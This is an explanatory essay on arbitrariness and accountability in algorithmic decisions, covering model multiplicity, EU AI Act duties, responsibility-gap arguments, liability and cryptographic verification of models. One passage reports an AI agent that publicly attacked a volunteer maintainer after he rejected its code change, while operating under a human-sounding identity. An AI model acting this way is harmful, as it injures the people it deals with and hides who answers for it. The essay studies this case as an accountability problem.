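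Statisticians divide a model's error into noise, bias and variance, which helps show what each party could have done about a mistake. Noise is the error that no model could remove. Bias arises when the chosen kind of model can't represent the real pattern, as in the four-group example. Variance arises because a different sample of training data would have produced a different model, and Cooper and colleagues measured this. A developer can reduce variance by training many models and taking a majority vote, but if the vote is 51 to 50, the result is little more than luck.

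Cooper and colleagues therefore let the program leave some people unclassified. With their usual setting, it classified a person only if no more than 14 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. On the income data, the error rate was 8 per cent for the people it classified and close to 40 per cent for those it did not, so disagreement between models was a useful warning of mistakes. On COMPAS, however, the same rule would have left almost half of the people unclassified, and somebody would have had to decide those cases in another way.

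The experiments also produced a result that matters to auditors. Single models often had quite different error rates for different demographic groups, but most of these gaps shrank to almost nothing once Cooper and colleagues combined many models. An auditor who tests only the deployed model may find a real disparity in that model without being able to tell whether it came from the data or from the luck of one training run. (People whom the deployed model treats worse are still worse off, whatever the cause.)

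More recent measurements are less alarming. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. Using records of 17,542 releases, they searched for simple points-based models that were accurate and had similar error rates across groups, and found 78 that performed almost equally well. On average, two of these models picked at random agreed about 91 per cent of the people released in 2019. If the models were wrong about 35 per cent of the time, as similar models in the study were, the lowest possible average agreement would have been about 54 per cent. The models assigned quite different points to the same facts but mostly made the same mistakes. They tended to disagree about people whose scores were near the threshold.

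This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. Agreement averaged 91 per cent, but there was still a good deal of ambiguity, since at least one of the 78 models gave a conflicting prediction for about 30 per cent of people. That figure is a minimum because Singh and Castillo, unlike Marx and colleagues, did not search for a conflicting model for each person. They also required that a worse record could never lower a person's score and that progress in rehabilitation could never raise it. They suggest that such requirements may have ruled out many models that would have disagreed. If so, a developer can reduce arbitrariness by building in what people already know about the problem.

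Counting yes-or-no answers misses changes in estimated risk that don't cross the threshold. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the two measures to risk scores by counting people whose estimated risk changes by at least some chosen amount. Suppose a lender chose 0.07. Our applicant, who scored 0.37, would count if a competing model scored him at 0.30 or lower, and that score would have got him the loan.

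Most of these measurements come from fairly simple models, because the measurements require training a great many models. Cooper and colleagues trained several million in about ten hours of computing. Nobody could do that with large language models, so comparable measurements for them are much harder to get.

### When a person makes the final decision

An arbitrary score does not have to lead to an arbitrary decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which studied one admissions round at a selective American university with 19,545 applications. They built two models to predict who would be admitted, one trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. Each model placed every applicant in one of ten bands. The two were about equally accurate overall but put 73.2 per cent of applicants in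 different bands. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's band the admissions officers saw.

This design avoids the unfairness of deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants, because every applicant got a score from a model that the university could reasonably have used anyway.

Among applicants whose bands differed, showing officers the better one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. That is probably right for large effects, but the experiment was less sensitive than its size suggests. The 95 per cent range runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect at the top of that range would have raised an applicant's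 chances by about a quarter.

The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Our lender, by contrast, automatically refuses everyone above 0.30. But human discretion does not always help. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a bail reform in Kentucky in which judges could override a recommendation based on a risk score. Judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

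### What the EU AI Act asks about individuals

If aggregate performance reveals so little about one person, a regulator might demand figures for individuals. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that European law already goes some way toward requiring this. The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in education, employment and access to essential services. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it.

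Frohnapfel and colleagues start from Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not define accuracy. In its instructions to the bodies drafting technical standards, the European Commission says accuracy means a system's capability to perform its task, and warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers information about the system's performance, including, "when appropriate", its performance regarding "specific persons". Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for the authorities, which must cover both the overall level of accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". The researchers conclude that an overall accuracy rate isn't enough, and that disagreement between models that perform almost equally well overall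 is a suitable way to measure performance for an individual.

The conclusion about overall rates is sound, but the Act's wording gives weaker support to the claim about individuals. The full phrase in both places is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that separate figures for men and women, or for different age groups, are enough. The duty in Article 13 also applies only when appropriate. And a provider usually doesn't know whom a deployer will use the system on, so it can't test the system on those people. Frohnapfel and colleagues recognise this last difficulty and propose that providers supply a tool that deployers can use to check each person. They acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of deployers.

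The tool would calculate a conflict ratio, the share of near-equal models that disagree with the majority about a person. If 120 of 200 models would approve our applicant and 80 would refuse him, his conflict ratio is 80/200, or 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, when the models are evenly split. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers involve a human in cases with a high ratio.

To obtain the models, a provider would retrain with different settings and on resampled data, then keep the versions whose accuracy is close to the best. Resampling proved essential in a test on artificial data where half of the cases were coin tosses by design. Training 10,000 models on the same data missed much of the conflict between models, while training just 200 on resampled data revealed much more of it. On COMPAS, 48 per cent of people were subject to some conflict among 500 models, compared with 52 per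 cent in a complete search that produced over two million models.

These results make the proposal look practical for small models, but the experiments used a generous definition of "close to the best". In the artificial test and in another on American employment data, a model qualified if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's. The best employment model was right 77.6 per cent of the time, so one with 68 per cent accuracy would also have qualified. A provider could reasonably object that some of the resulting conflict comes from including worse models.

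A more basic problem is that a low conflict ratio doesn't show that a prediction about one person is reliable. Every good model will predict that the 1,000 applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying will repay, so their conflict ratio is zero, but each prediction has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. A low ratio shows only that the choice among the tested models made no difference to a person. A deployer would also need to see the estimated probability and evidence that such estimates have been right in the past.

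None of this binds providers yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards will probably determine how much providers must consider individuals.

### Is an arbitrary refusal a wrong?

Suppose our applicant learns that his conflict ratio is 0.4. The lender's model is as accurate as any other, and the lender applied it to everyone the same way. Has the lender wronged him?

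Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness is not in itself a moral concern, except in special circumstances. One reason to agree is that switching to an equally accurate model wouldn't reduce the number of mistakes. If two models each get a different 100 people wrong, replacing one with the other rescues 100 people and harms another 100. The applicant can complain that a different model would have approved him, but somebody else could make the same complaint about that model, and it's hard to see why his claim should be stronger.

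Creel and Hellman are concerned that when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, the same person may lose one opportunity after another for no good reason. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about one creditworthy applicant in 100,000 will be wrongly refused by all five. If they all use the same model, one in ten will. The total number of wrongful refusals is the same, but in the second case they all fall on the same people, who can't borrow from any of the five lenders.

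On Creel and Hellman's view, it may well be better for five lenders to use five different models than to share one, even though they would treat similar applicants less consistently. This is awkward for the usual idea that consistency is fair.

Others think that even a single arbitrary decision is a problem. Cooper and colleagues call such a decision intuitively unfair and say that it casts doubt on the legitimacy of automated decisions. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, a dissertation that includes the same study, Cooper (2024) connects arbitrary decisions with due process, the legal principle that authorities must follow fair procedures before they take something away from a person. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose results depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the prediction.

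These objections are strongest where an organisation is punishing someone or taking away their liberty. Singh and Castillo argue from the principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the near-equal models assigns. They call this a built-in appeal, which would help prisoners who can't see the scoring rule and so have little chance of challenging it. Among people released in 2019, this method wrongly rated 28 per cent of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with 43 per cent for comparable single models. But it missed 31 per cent of actual reoffenders, up from 17 per cent, and those mistakes harm other people.

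The rule would work less well for a university with a fixed number of places, since every doubtful applicant it admitted would displace someone else. A lender is somewhere in between, because it could approve everyone whom any good model would approve, but it would have more defaults and might charge other borrowers more to cover them.

Creel and Hellman seem right that a single arbitrary refusal doesn't wrong the applicant merely because another model would have approved him, since he had no right to the more favourable model. But he may have a fair complaint about what the lender tells him. If 120 of 200 equally good models would have approved him, the lender can't honestly claim that his financial record ruled him out, because the decision depended on which model it chose. The lender could tell him this and have an employee review his file. But it wouldn't know there was anything to disclose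 unless it had checked whether other models gave the same result.

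## Whether anyone is responsible for what a developer could not foresee

The lender sees each score before it refuses anyone, but the company that developed the model does not. It may have sold the software years before the applicant filled in his form, and nobody there could have predicted his score. If the refusal was a mistake, can anyone fairly blame the company? One well-known argument in philosophy concludes that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody is to blame.

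### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how we assign responsibility for ordinary products. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows roughly what a candle does, and this knowledge gives the owner control over it, as an operating manual does for a more complicated product. Candles don't normally explode, so the owner had no control over the explosion.

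Learning machines upset this arrangement, because no manual can list what they will do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. Someone who cannot predict what a machine will do in a particular situation does not have that control over what it does there.
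3. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does there.
5. Nobody else has more control over the machine than they do.
6. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

Matthias leaves the fifth step unstated, and mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He imagines an office tower whose elevators learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may have a proof that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but the proof doesn't help predict his wait. Elevators that learn by trial and error must sometimes make errors, so Matthias thinks an error no longer shows that someone did bad work.

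Whether developers can predict a system's behavior depends on the system. The elevators keep learning after installation, so the manufacturer has to predict the behavior of a changing system. The lender's model has fixed weights, so anyone who had our applicant's details the day before he applied could have run the model and known his score. The developer couldn't foresee that score because it didn't know he would apply, and nobody can test all 10^40 possible applications in advance. The lender didn't need to foresee the score because it could read the result before acting. The argument therefore applies better to the developer than to the lender, and it applies best when software acts before anyone has seen the output, as an elevator or an AI agent does.

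Matthias concedes in his footnotes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators of this type if it did not properly advertise the dangers. He also concedes that the elevators' behaviour may be predictable statistically (in his example, 97 per cent of them run within 1 per cent of their best performance), but dismisses this because a statistic cannot guarantee that a machine won't make errors. Much of the case for a responsibility gap depends on whether he is right to dismiss it.

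### Intent and causation in court

Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that the law relies on evidence of what people thought and planned. A court can read a trader's emails or cross-examine her, but it can't do either with a neural network.

Suppose a firm tells a trading program to maximise profit, and the program learns to place large orders and withdraw them once the price has moved. A private claim of manipulation in American commodity markets requires that someone acted with the "conscious object of influencing prices". The firm wanted profit and didn't know how the program was making it, so the claim fails. Other legal tests depend on the reasons for a decision, which a government agency may be unable to give if it relied on an opaque model. Some discrimination claims can't proceed unless the claimant shows discriminatory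 intent.

Bathaee thinks causation tests fail too. Courts often ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and he argues that nobody can prove this if the creators didn't know what the system would do. He concedes that the problem is less severe for "weak black boxes", models whose inputs can be roughly ranked by importance through experiments. The lender's model is one of these, since an engineer can change one missed payment and run the model again.

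He is persuasive about laws that require a purpose, but his claim about causation goes too far. One of his own footnotes suggests as much, quoting a textbook by the law professor Dan Dobbs in which the defendant must have been able to foresee "the kind of harm that was actually suffered". A firm that lets a program make money in any way it can find should expect market manipulation to be one of the ways, because human traders have long made money like that. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault when systems powered by AI put humans in danger?* (2021) describes work by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, who identified four foreseeable points of failure in autonomous systems. One is that developers don't tell buyers about the many ways the sensors may fail to recognise an object. A developer can give that warning without knowing which object the sensors will miss.

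Bathaee's proposed remedy also relies on what people can control in advance. When a system acts autonomously, he wants liability to depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it and how carefully they monitored it. This makes sense only if people can be careless with a system even when they can't predict its outputs.

### Excuses older than deep learning

A harmed person may fail to find anyone to blame even when somebody is at fault. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to identifying the people who ought to answer for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revises them for machine learning.

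| Barrier | How it worked in 1996 | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Many teams and suppliers contribute parts, and no one person makes all the decisions | Separate groups may define the task, collect data, train the model and monitor it, often starting from another company's model |
| Bugs | Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software | Wrong classifications and random outputs really are part of how the method works |
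| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine that has taken over a human's task | Developers call systems intelligent, and can point to an error rate or to chance |
| Ownership without liability | Companies claim property rights in software but disclaim responsibility for harm | Companies refuse audits on grounds of trade secrecy, or blame the user |

The Ariane 5 failure was a problem of many hands, and it involved no machine learning. But machine learning makes bugs a more plausible excuse. Cooper and colleagues say that in 1996 it may have been evident that calling certain errors bugs was a way to dodge blame, but that statistical models have errors no programmer could remove. *Follow the Norm* (2026) counts bugs that arise from probabilistic outputs among the barriers to accountability.

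Cooper and colleagues give the example of software that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misreads a patient's scan, the developer can reply that it expected six mistakes in every hundred and that the software is performing as expected. If accuracy later drops well below 94 per cent, the developer can call the drop a bug. By switching between these two excuses, the developer can avoid responsibility for any of the software's mistakes.

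The reply leaves out the human decisions behind the error rate. People chose the data and the type of model, and decided that 94 per cent accuracy was good enough. Some of the six mistakes may be unavoidable, but somebody still decided to use the software on patients. What counts as unavoidable can also change. For example, many researchers developed training methods to reduce discrimination by models trained on biased data, rather than accept it as inherent, and a developer who ignores those methods now has less of an excuse.

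These barriers are a different problem from Matthias's gap. Better records and a clear division of duties should help to find the person at fault when so many people are involved that it is hard to tell who it is, but if Matthias is right, no such person exists.

### Asking for the grounds of a decision

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly beyond understanding. He calls the opposite claim a category error because it treats inscrutability as a fact about the machine, when it depends on the people who designed, built and used the system. Somebody had grounds, good or bad, for judging the system fit for a purpose, and an overseer can ask what they were.

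He distinguishes between intensional and extensional understanding of a system, terms he takes from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule (even numbers between 1 and 9), while an extensional definition lists the members (2, 4, 6, 8). Intensional understanding of a system means knowing its goals, how its makers designed it to meet them, and why they chose that design. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and real-world outcomes.

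An intensional review of our lender would examine who chose the 0.30 threshold, what alternatives they considered and why they never asked for payslips. An extensional review would check how many past borrowers with scores near 0.37 defaulted, and whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

Reviewing a model's design and measuring its results can each catch problems that the other misses. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. This may be true in the data, so accuracy tests might not reveal a problem. A reviewer examining the design would object that nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and that borrowers could cheat by buying a suit. With COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, measurement exposed the problem. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice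 as often as white ones. This followed from differences in arrest rates and a design requirement that a score should mean the same risk for everyone.

Kroll also rejects an individual right to explanation as the remedy for opacity. A correct account of our applicant's score wouldn't tell him whether the model treats women worse than men, and it would give him no power over the lender. It might not help him understand the decision either, since many explanations describe only the mechanism. Software can also produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and people tend to trust answers from machines. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) reports a similar criticism, that programs which explain a black-box model by approximating it afterwards merely rationalise its outputs.

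*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the ability to explain decisions is what matters in the end. It recommends against AI that largely replaces human decision-making and leaves people to check the outputs, but accepts opaque systems in supporting roles, even for high-risk decisions. The paper seems right about what the applicant is owed, because he can't easily challenge a wrongly recorded missed payment without knowing that it counted against him. Kroll is more convincing about who is responsible, because a lender that can't explain a particular score can still succeed or fail in defending its decision to rely on the model.

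A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, shows what it can mean to ask for grounds. As Killoran and Park (2026) recount in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They claim that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool served only as a guide. According to *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, a federal court ordered the company in March 2026 to produce policies, training materials and details of how its AI review board works. Those documents could show what the company knew and why it kept using the tool, even if nobody ever interprets a single weight. (If the 90 per cent figure comes from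 appeals, it may overstate the error rate, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.)

Kroll's argument works best when one organisation builds a system for one purpose. A company that trains a general language model can say that it never judged the model fit for lending. A lender that uses the model did judge it fit, but may know little about how the company trained it. An overseer can still question each about its own decision, but perhaps neither checked whether the model was suitable for lending. Cooper and colleagues note that harm often arises in this gap between general design and specific use.

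Kroll also sometimes writes as if opacity were always a choice. A lender can choose a simpler model, but once it has chosen a large neural network, it can't choose to make the weights readable. Kroll can still claim that somebody can answer for the choice of model, but Matthias would reply that answering for the choice of a machine isn't the same as answering for what it did.

### Predicting a rate without predicting a case

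The elevator manufacturer could not have known that this executive would be stranded on this floor. But suppose its tests showed that one journey in 100,000 involves a half-hour wait. In a tower with 5,000 journeys a day, that would happen about once every 20 days. The manufacturer can prevent these waits without knowing when they would occur, by adding a fixed rule that sends an elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the network recommends.

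In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of negligence, the legal term for carelessness that causes harm. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a long wait costs someone £200 on average, 18 long waits a year cost £3,600. A manufacturer that left out the five-minute rule to save £500 a year would therefore be negligent. The only facts about the harm that the test requires are its rate and the average loss, which are the statistics Matthias dismisses.

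The second step of Matthias's argument looks wrong. A manufacturer can have a good deal of control over whether a machine causes a certain kind of harm, even if it can't predict what the machine will do on a particular day. Matthias is right that a statistic guarantees nothing, but we don't demand guarantees from people before we blame them. If a bus company skipped brake inspections and a bus crashed as a result, we would blame the company even though it couldn't have known which bus would crash. Kroll makes a similar point about medicine, where doctors often can't foresee the outcome of a treatment but we still punish those who fall below the accepted standard of care.

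This requires someone to have measured the rate. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that a lack of understanding doesn't necessarily remove responsibility from an organisation that had a duty to find out. Ignorance may therefore not excuse a company that never tested its elevators. For a system that keeps learning, the duty would have to continue after the sale, because the rate may change.

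Deciding what counts as the same kind of harm is harder. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Perhaps nobody foresaw the galloping, but anyone who sells a robot that moves around a family home can foresee that it might hit a child, and could limit its speed. The harm was unforeseeable if we describe it as "a robot galloping to save power injures a child", but if we describe it as "the product injures someone", nearly every accident is foreseeable and the test excludes almost nothing. Courts have to choose a description between these two. A developer has an excuse when a system causes a kind of harm that no reasonable precaution would have addressed, but the excuse gets weaker after the first incident, because developers then know that this kind of harm can happen.

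Knowing how often a harm will happen usually isn't enough to make it intentional. According to Dobbs, a person intends a result if they act to bring it about, or if they know to a substantial certainty that it will happen. If long waits occur independently at a rate of 18 a year, the chance of a year without one is about 1 in 66 million, so the manufacturer is practically certain that somebody will be stranded. If that were enough, every large carmaker would count as intentionally injuring people, since it knows that some of its cars will crash. American legal commentary avoids this result by limiting the test to certainty that a particular person, or someone in a small group, will be harmed.

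The UnitedHealth allegations describe something worse than knowing an error rate. A company that relied on wrongful denials to save money, and on patients not appealing, would have made the errors part of its plan, even if it didn't know which patients would be affected. If the company had merely failed to check a guide that turned out to be poor, the charge would be carelessness.

This still leaves a gap, though a smaller one than Matthias describes. If a trading program manipulates a market and its owner neither wanted nor expected this, nobody has committed an offence that requires purpose. The owner may have been negligent, but negligence often carries a lighter penalty. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes asking whose intent, at which stage of a system's development, did most to shape the conditions that made an output possible. This could help a court divide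 responsibility between a developer and a user, but it wouldn't show that either intended the harm, since people can create the conditions for things they never wanted.

### Who pays when nobody is to blame

Suppose the five-minute rule would cost £10,000 a year because it makes everyone else wait longer. On Hand's test the manufacturer may leave it out, so nobody has been negligent when the executive misses his meeting. He has still lost money. Should he bear the loss himself?

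*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* (2026) separates the question of who is to blame from that of who must compensate. It argues that the two require different information and that answering one doesn't settle the other. Blaming an elevator manufacturer requires knowing what it knew or should have found out, but making it compensate someone for a loss may require knowing only that its elevator caused the loss, provided the law has assigned such losses to manufacturers. Opacity makes blame harder to establish, but it often doesn't hide the facts needed for compensation.

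Strict liability requires a party to pay for harm without proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms to which many people contributed, because otherwise the victims bear the losses from bad luck. They would impose it on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. This approach is attractive because, as the legal scholar Pinchas Huberman points out, a learning machine's harmful effects may not be traceable to any wrongful act by its designers, manufacturers or users.

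Bathaee objects that strict liability gives developers no useful incentive, since they can't take precautions against effects they can't foresee. But in the elevator example, a manufacturer that pays for every long wait has a reason to look for a cheaper version of the five-minute rule and to stop selling elevators in buildings where they work badly. It can also buy insurance, because insurers price policies based on how often claims occur and don't need to know who will claim. His other objection, that large claims would drive out small firms and favour established ones, is more serious, because insurance is hardest to price for new systems with no record of claims.

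Matthias accepts that society can spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. His *From coder to creator* (2009) proposes five criteria for treating a machine as responsible in a purely legal sense. This might give a court a defendant, but the machine could pay only with money someone provided. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. That is a question of power over known companies, whether or not anyone can predict a machine.

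### Whether an arrangement can leave nobody to answer

Even if victims always received compensation, they might also want an admission of fault or a promise that the harm won't happen again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the responsibility gap is at least four gaps. Matthias's gap concerns culpability, or whether we can fairly blame anyone. The others arise when people can't explain their own actions to those affected, when public bodies can't account for their decisions to citizens, and when the people who build or use a system don't take enough responsibility for preventing harm. The causes can be organisational and legal as well as technical, so systems that don't learn can have these gaps too.

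Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that there is no gap because responsibility takes several forms. When one fails, we can still use others, for example by demanding reasons or changing how people and machines behave in future. Some of this disagreement is about words, since Tigard could accept that nobody deserves blame for the executive's wait, and Matthias could accept that the manufacturer must explain itself. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci seem right that a demand for reasons can also fail, as it would if the lender kept no records and so had no reasons to give.

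Trying too hard to fill the gap can also lead to blaming the wrong person. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure. If our lender paid an employee to approve 200 automatic refusals an hour, it would be easy but wrong to blame her. Matthias's first premise, that blame requires control, is a reason to excuse her, but much less of a reason to excuse the managers who set her quota.

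In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions cannot be made accountable. They reviewed 15 papers, analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, and compiled 20 conditions that prevent accountability. For example, responsibility may be spread across several companies, and software can't suffer a punishment.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for these conditions in the case of OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent had its own accounts under a human-sounding identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. OpenClaw's licence disclaimed all liability. The researchers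 found 17 of their 20 conditions.

Several of the conditions hold for every program, so that number is less striking than it sounds. For example, a word processor can't be sent to prison, but we still hold its manufacturer to account. Nguyen and colleagues also claim only that nobody can be accountable under the current arrangement, and they accept that most of the conditions would disappear if people changed the rules. Where accountability is impossible because the only candidate is a machine, they suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting the use of such systems.

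The volunteer's main problem was that he didn't know whom to ask, so a rule requiring every agent to have a registered owner would have helped him more than a complete explanation of the model's weights. The loan applicant already knows to ask the lender. The lender can give him its test results and its reasons for trusting the model, but he still has to take its word that the model it tested is the one that rejected his application.

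## Proving that a decision followed a fixed procedure

A dishonest lender could show auditors a well-tested model and use a different one on its customers. Volkswagen did something similar when it designed engine software to defeat emissions tests. A mismatch can also arise without intent to deceive. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before an election, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions under pressure to include new features or bug fixes.

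The proposed remedy uses cryptography. The operator fixes its procedure in advance and publishes a short code that commits it to that procedure. It can later prove that each decision followed the procedure while keeping the rules secret, even if nobody can explain how the procedure works.

### What publishing the code leaves open

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing a system's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that it treated people fairly. Reading and testing code can miss a lot, especially with a neural network. Even someone who understood the code perfectly couldn't tell whether the disclosed program was the one that made the decision. The operator can provide a log of what the program did, but someone can rewrite the log, as attackers who break into computers often do. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so any version the operator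 discloses is already out of date.

Disclosure can also do harm. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, tax cheats would avoid showing them. And outsiders could check a lender's decisions against its code only if the lender also published its customers' finances.

Disclosure isn't always necessary because outsiders can verify some facts about a procedure without seeing it. The most important of these for Kroll and colleagues is procedural regularity, which means that the operator made every decision under rules it had fixed in advance and applied consistently to everyone. They trace the idea to due process in American constitutional law, which requires rules to be general and not designed for one person's case. It has four parts:

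| Requirement | What it would stop our lender from doing |
|---|---|
| The operator uses the same policy for every decision | Running a stricter model on applicants it dislikes |
| The operator fixes and records the policy before it knows whom the policy will affect | Picking a model because it refuses a particular person |
| A reviewer can reproduce each decision from the policy and the inputs | Typing in a refusal by hand and attributing it to the model |
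| No interested party controls any random inputs | Rerunning a random process until it gives the desired answer |

Fixing the policy early is especially important in machine learning. If 80 of 200 equally accurate models would refuse our applicant, a lender with a grudge could install one of the 80 and truthfully tell a court that no other model was more accurate. It couldn't do this if it had fixed its model before it knew he would apply. His refusal would still depend on an arbitrary choice of model, but he would know that nobody had chosen the model to refuse him.

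### Sealing a model

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The operator can't change what is inside, and nobody else can read it until the operator opens it. One common way to make a commitment uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. The lender would proceed as follows:

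1. It generates a long random number, the opening key.
2. It attaches the key to the file of weights and hashes the two together. The result is the commitment.
3. It publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
4. If a court later wants to see the model, the lender hands over the file and the key. The court hashes them and checks that the result matches what the lender published.

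The key prevents guessing. If the lender committed to its threshold of 0.30 by hashing the number alone, a competitor could hash every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. Adding a long secret key before hashing creates far too many combinations to try.

Kroll and colleagues caution that their tools can't directly verify a rule that a machine has learned, because no designer fixed it. But once training is over, the weights are a file like any other, and the lender can commit to them without understanding them. (If the model keeps learning, the lender needs a new commitment for each version.)

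The lender could also refuse to open the envelope, or could have sealed gibberish in it. A court might then presume that the missing information was unfavorable to the lender, as American courts can when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. Kroll and colleagues prefer that the operator prove, at the time of the decision, that its commitments are genuine.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

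A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the operator makes separate cryptographic commitments to its policy, a person's data and the decision. It then proves that applying the committed policy to the committed data gives the committed decision.

A toy example shows how the lender can prove this without opening anything. Suppose the lender's secret policy is to add 4 to the number on an applicant's form. The form contains a 3, so the score is 7. The lender commits to all three numbers and wants to convince an auditor that the first two add up to the third. To keep the numbers small, sums in this example keep only their last digit. The lender uses a kind of commitment that people can add without unsealing, so the auditor can combine a sealed 4 and a sealed 9 into a commitment to their sum.

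The lender picks two random digits, say 9 and 6, and adds them to get 5. It commits to these three numbers, called masks. The auditor then combines each mask with the secret number above it:

| | Policy | Form | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret numbers | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Masks | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Masked numbers | 3 | 9 | 2 |

Next, the auditor tosses a coin. On heads, the lender opens the masks, and the auditor checks that 9 + 6 ends in 5. On tails, the lender opens the masked numbers, and the auditor checks that 3 + 9 ends in 2. Either row looks random by itself, so it reveals nothing about the secret numbers.

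If the lender had lied and sealed a score of 8, at least one of the two checks would fail, because if both rows added up correctly, the secret numbers would too. The lender doesn't know which row the auditor will ask for, so the auditor catches it at least half the time. They repeat this 20 times, with new masks each time, because anyone who saw both rows for the same masks could subtract one from the other and recover the secret numbers. A lying lender would pass all 20 rounds at most about once in a million attempts.

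Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, which more elaborate versions of this method can handle. Practical systems usually replace the coin tosses with numbers calculated by hashing the operator's own messages, so the operator can publish a single proof that anyone can check.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system of this kind for language models. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights. An auditor sends an input, receives an output and a proof, and checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. Each layer has its own proof, tied to one commitment to the numbers entering the layer and another to the numbers leaving it. The numbers leaving one layer must match those entering the next, so the provider can't replace a layer in the middle without detection. Non-linear functions don't fit easily into the arithmetic used for the proofs,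 so the system looks up their values in tables of 65,536 entries and proves that each value came from the right table.

### A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100

Random choices are often useful. If a tax authority picks some people to audit at random, nobody can be sure of avoiding an audit. A lottery is also a fair way to divide visas among equally deserving applicants. But Kroll and colleagues point out that randomness makes cheating hard to prove, because any outcome a random process could have produced is consistent with its design.

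A decision might depend on a coin biased to land heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result was improper, because the coin should land tails about once in every 100 tosses.

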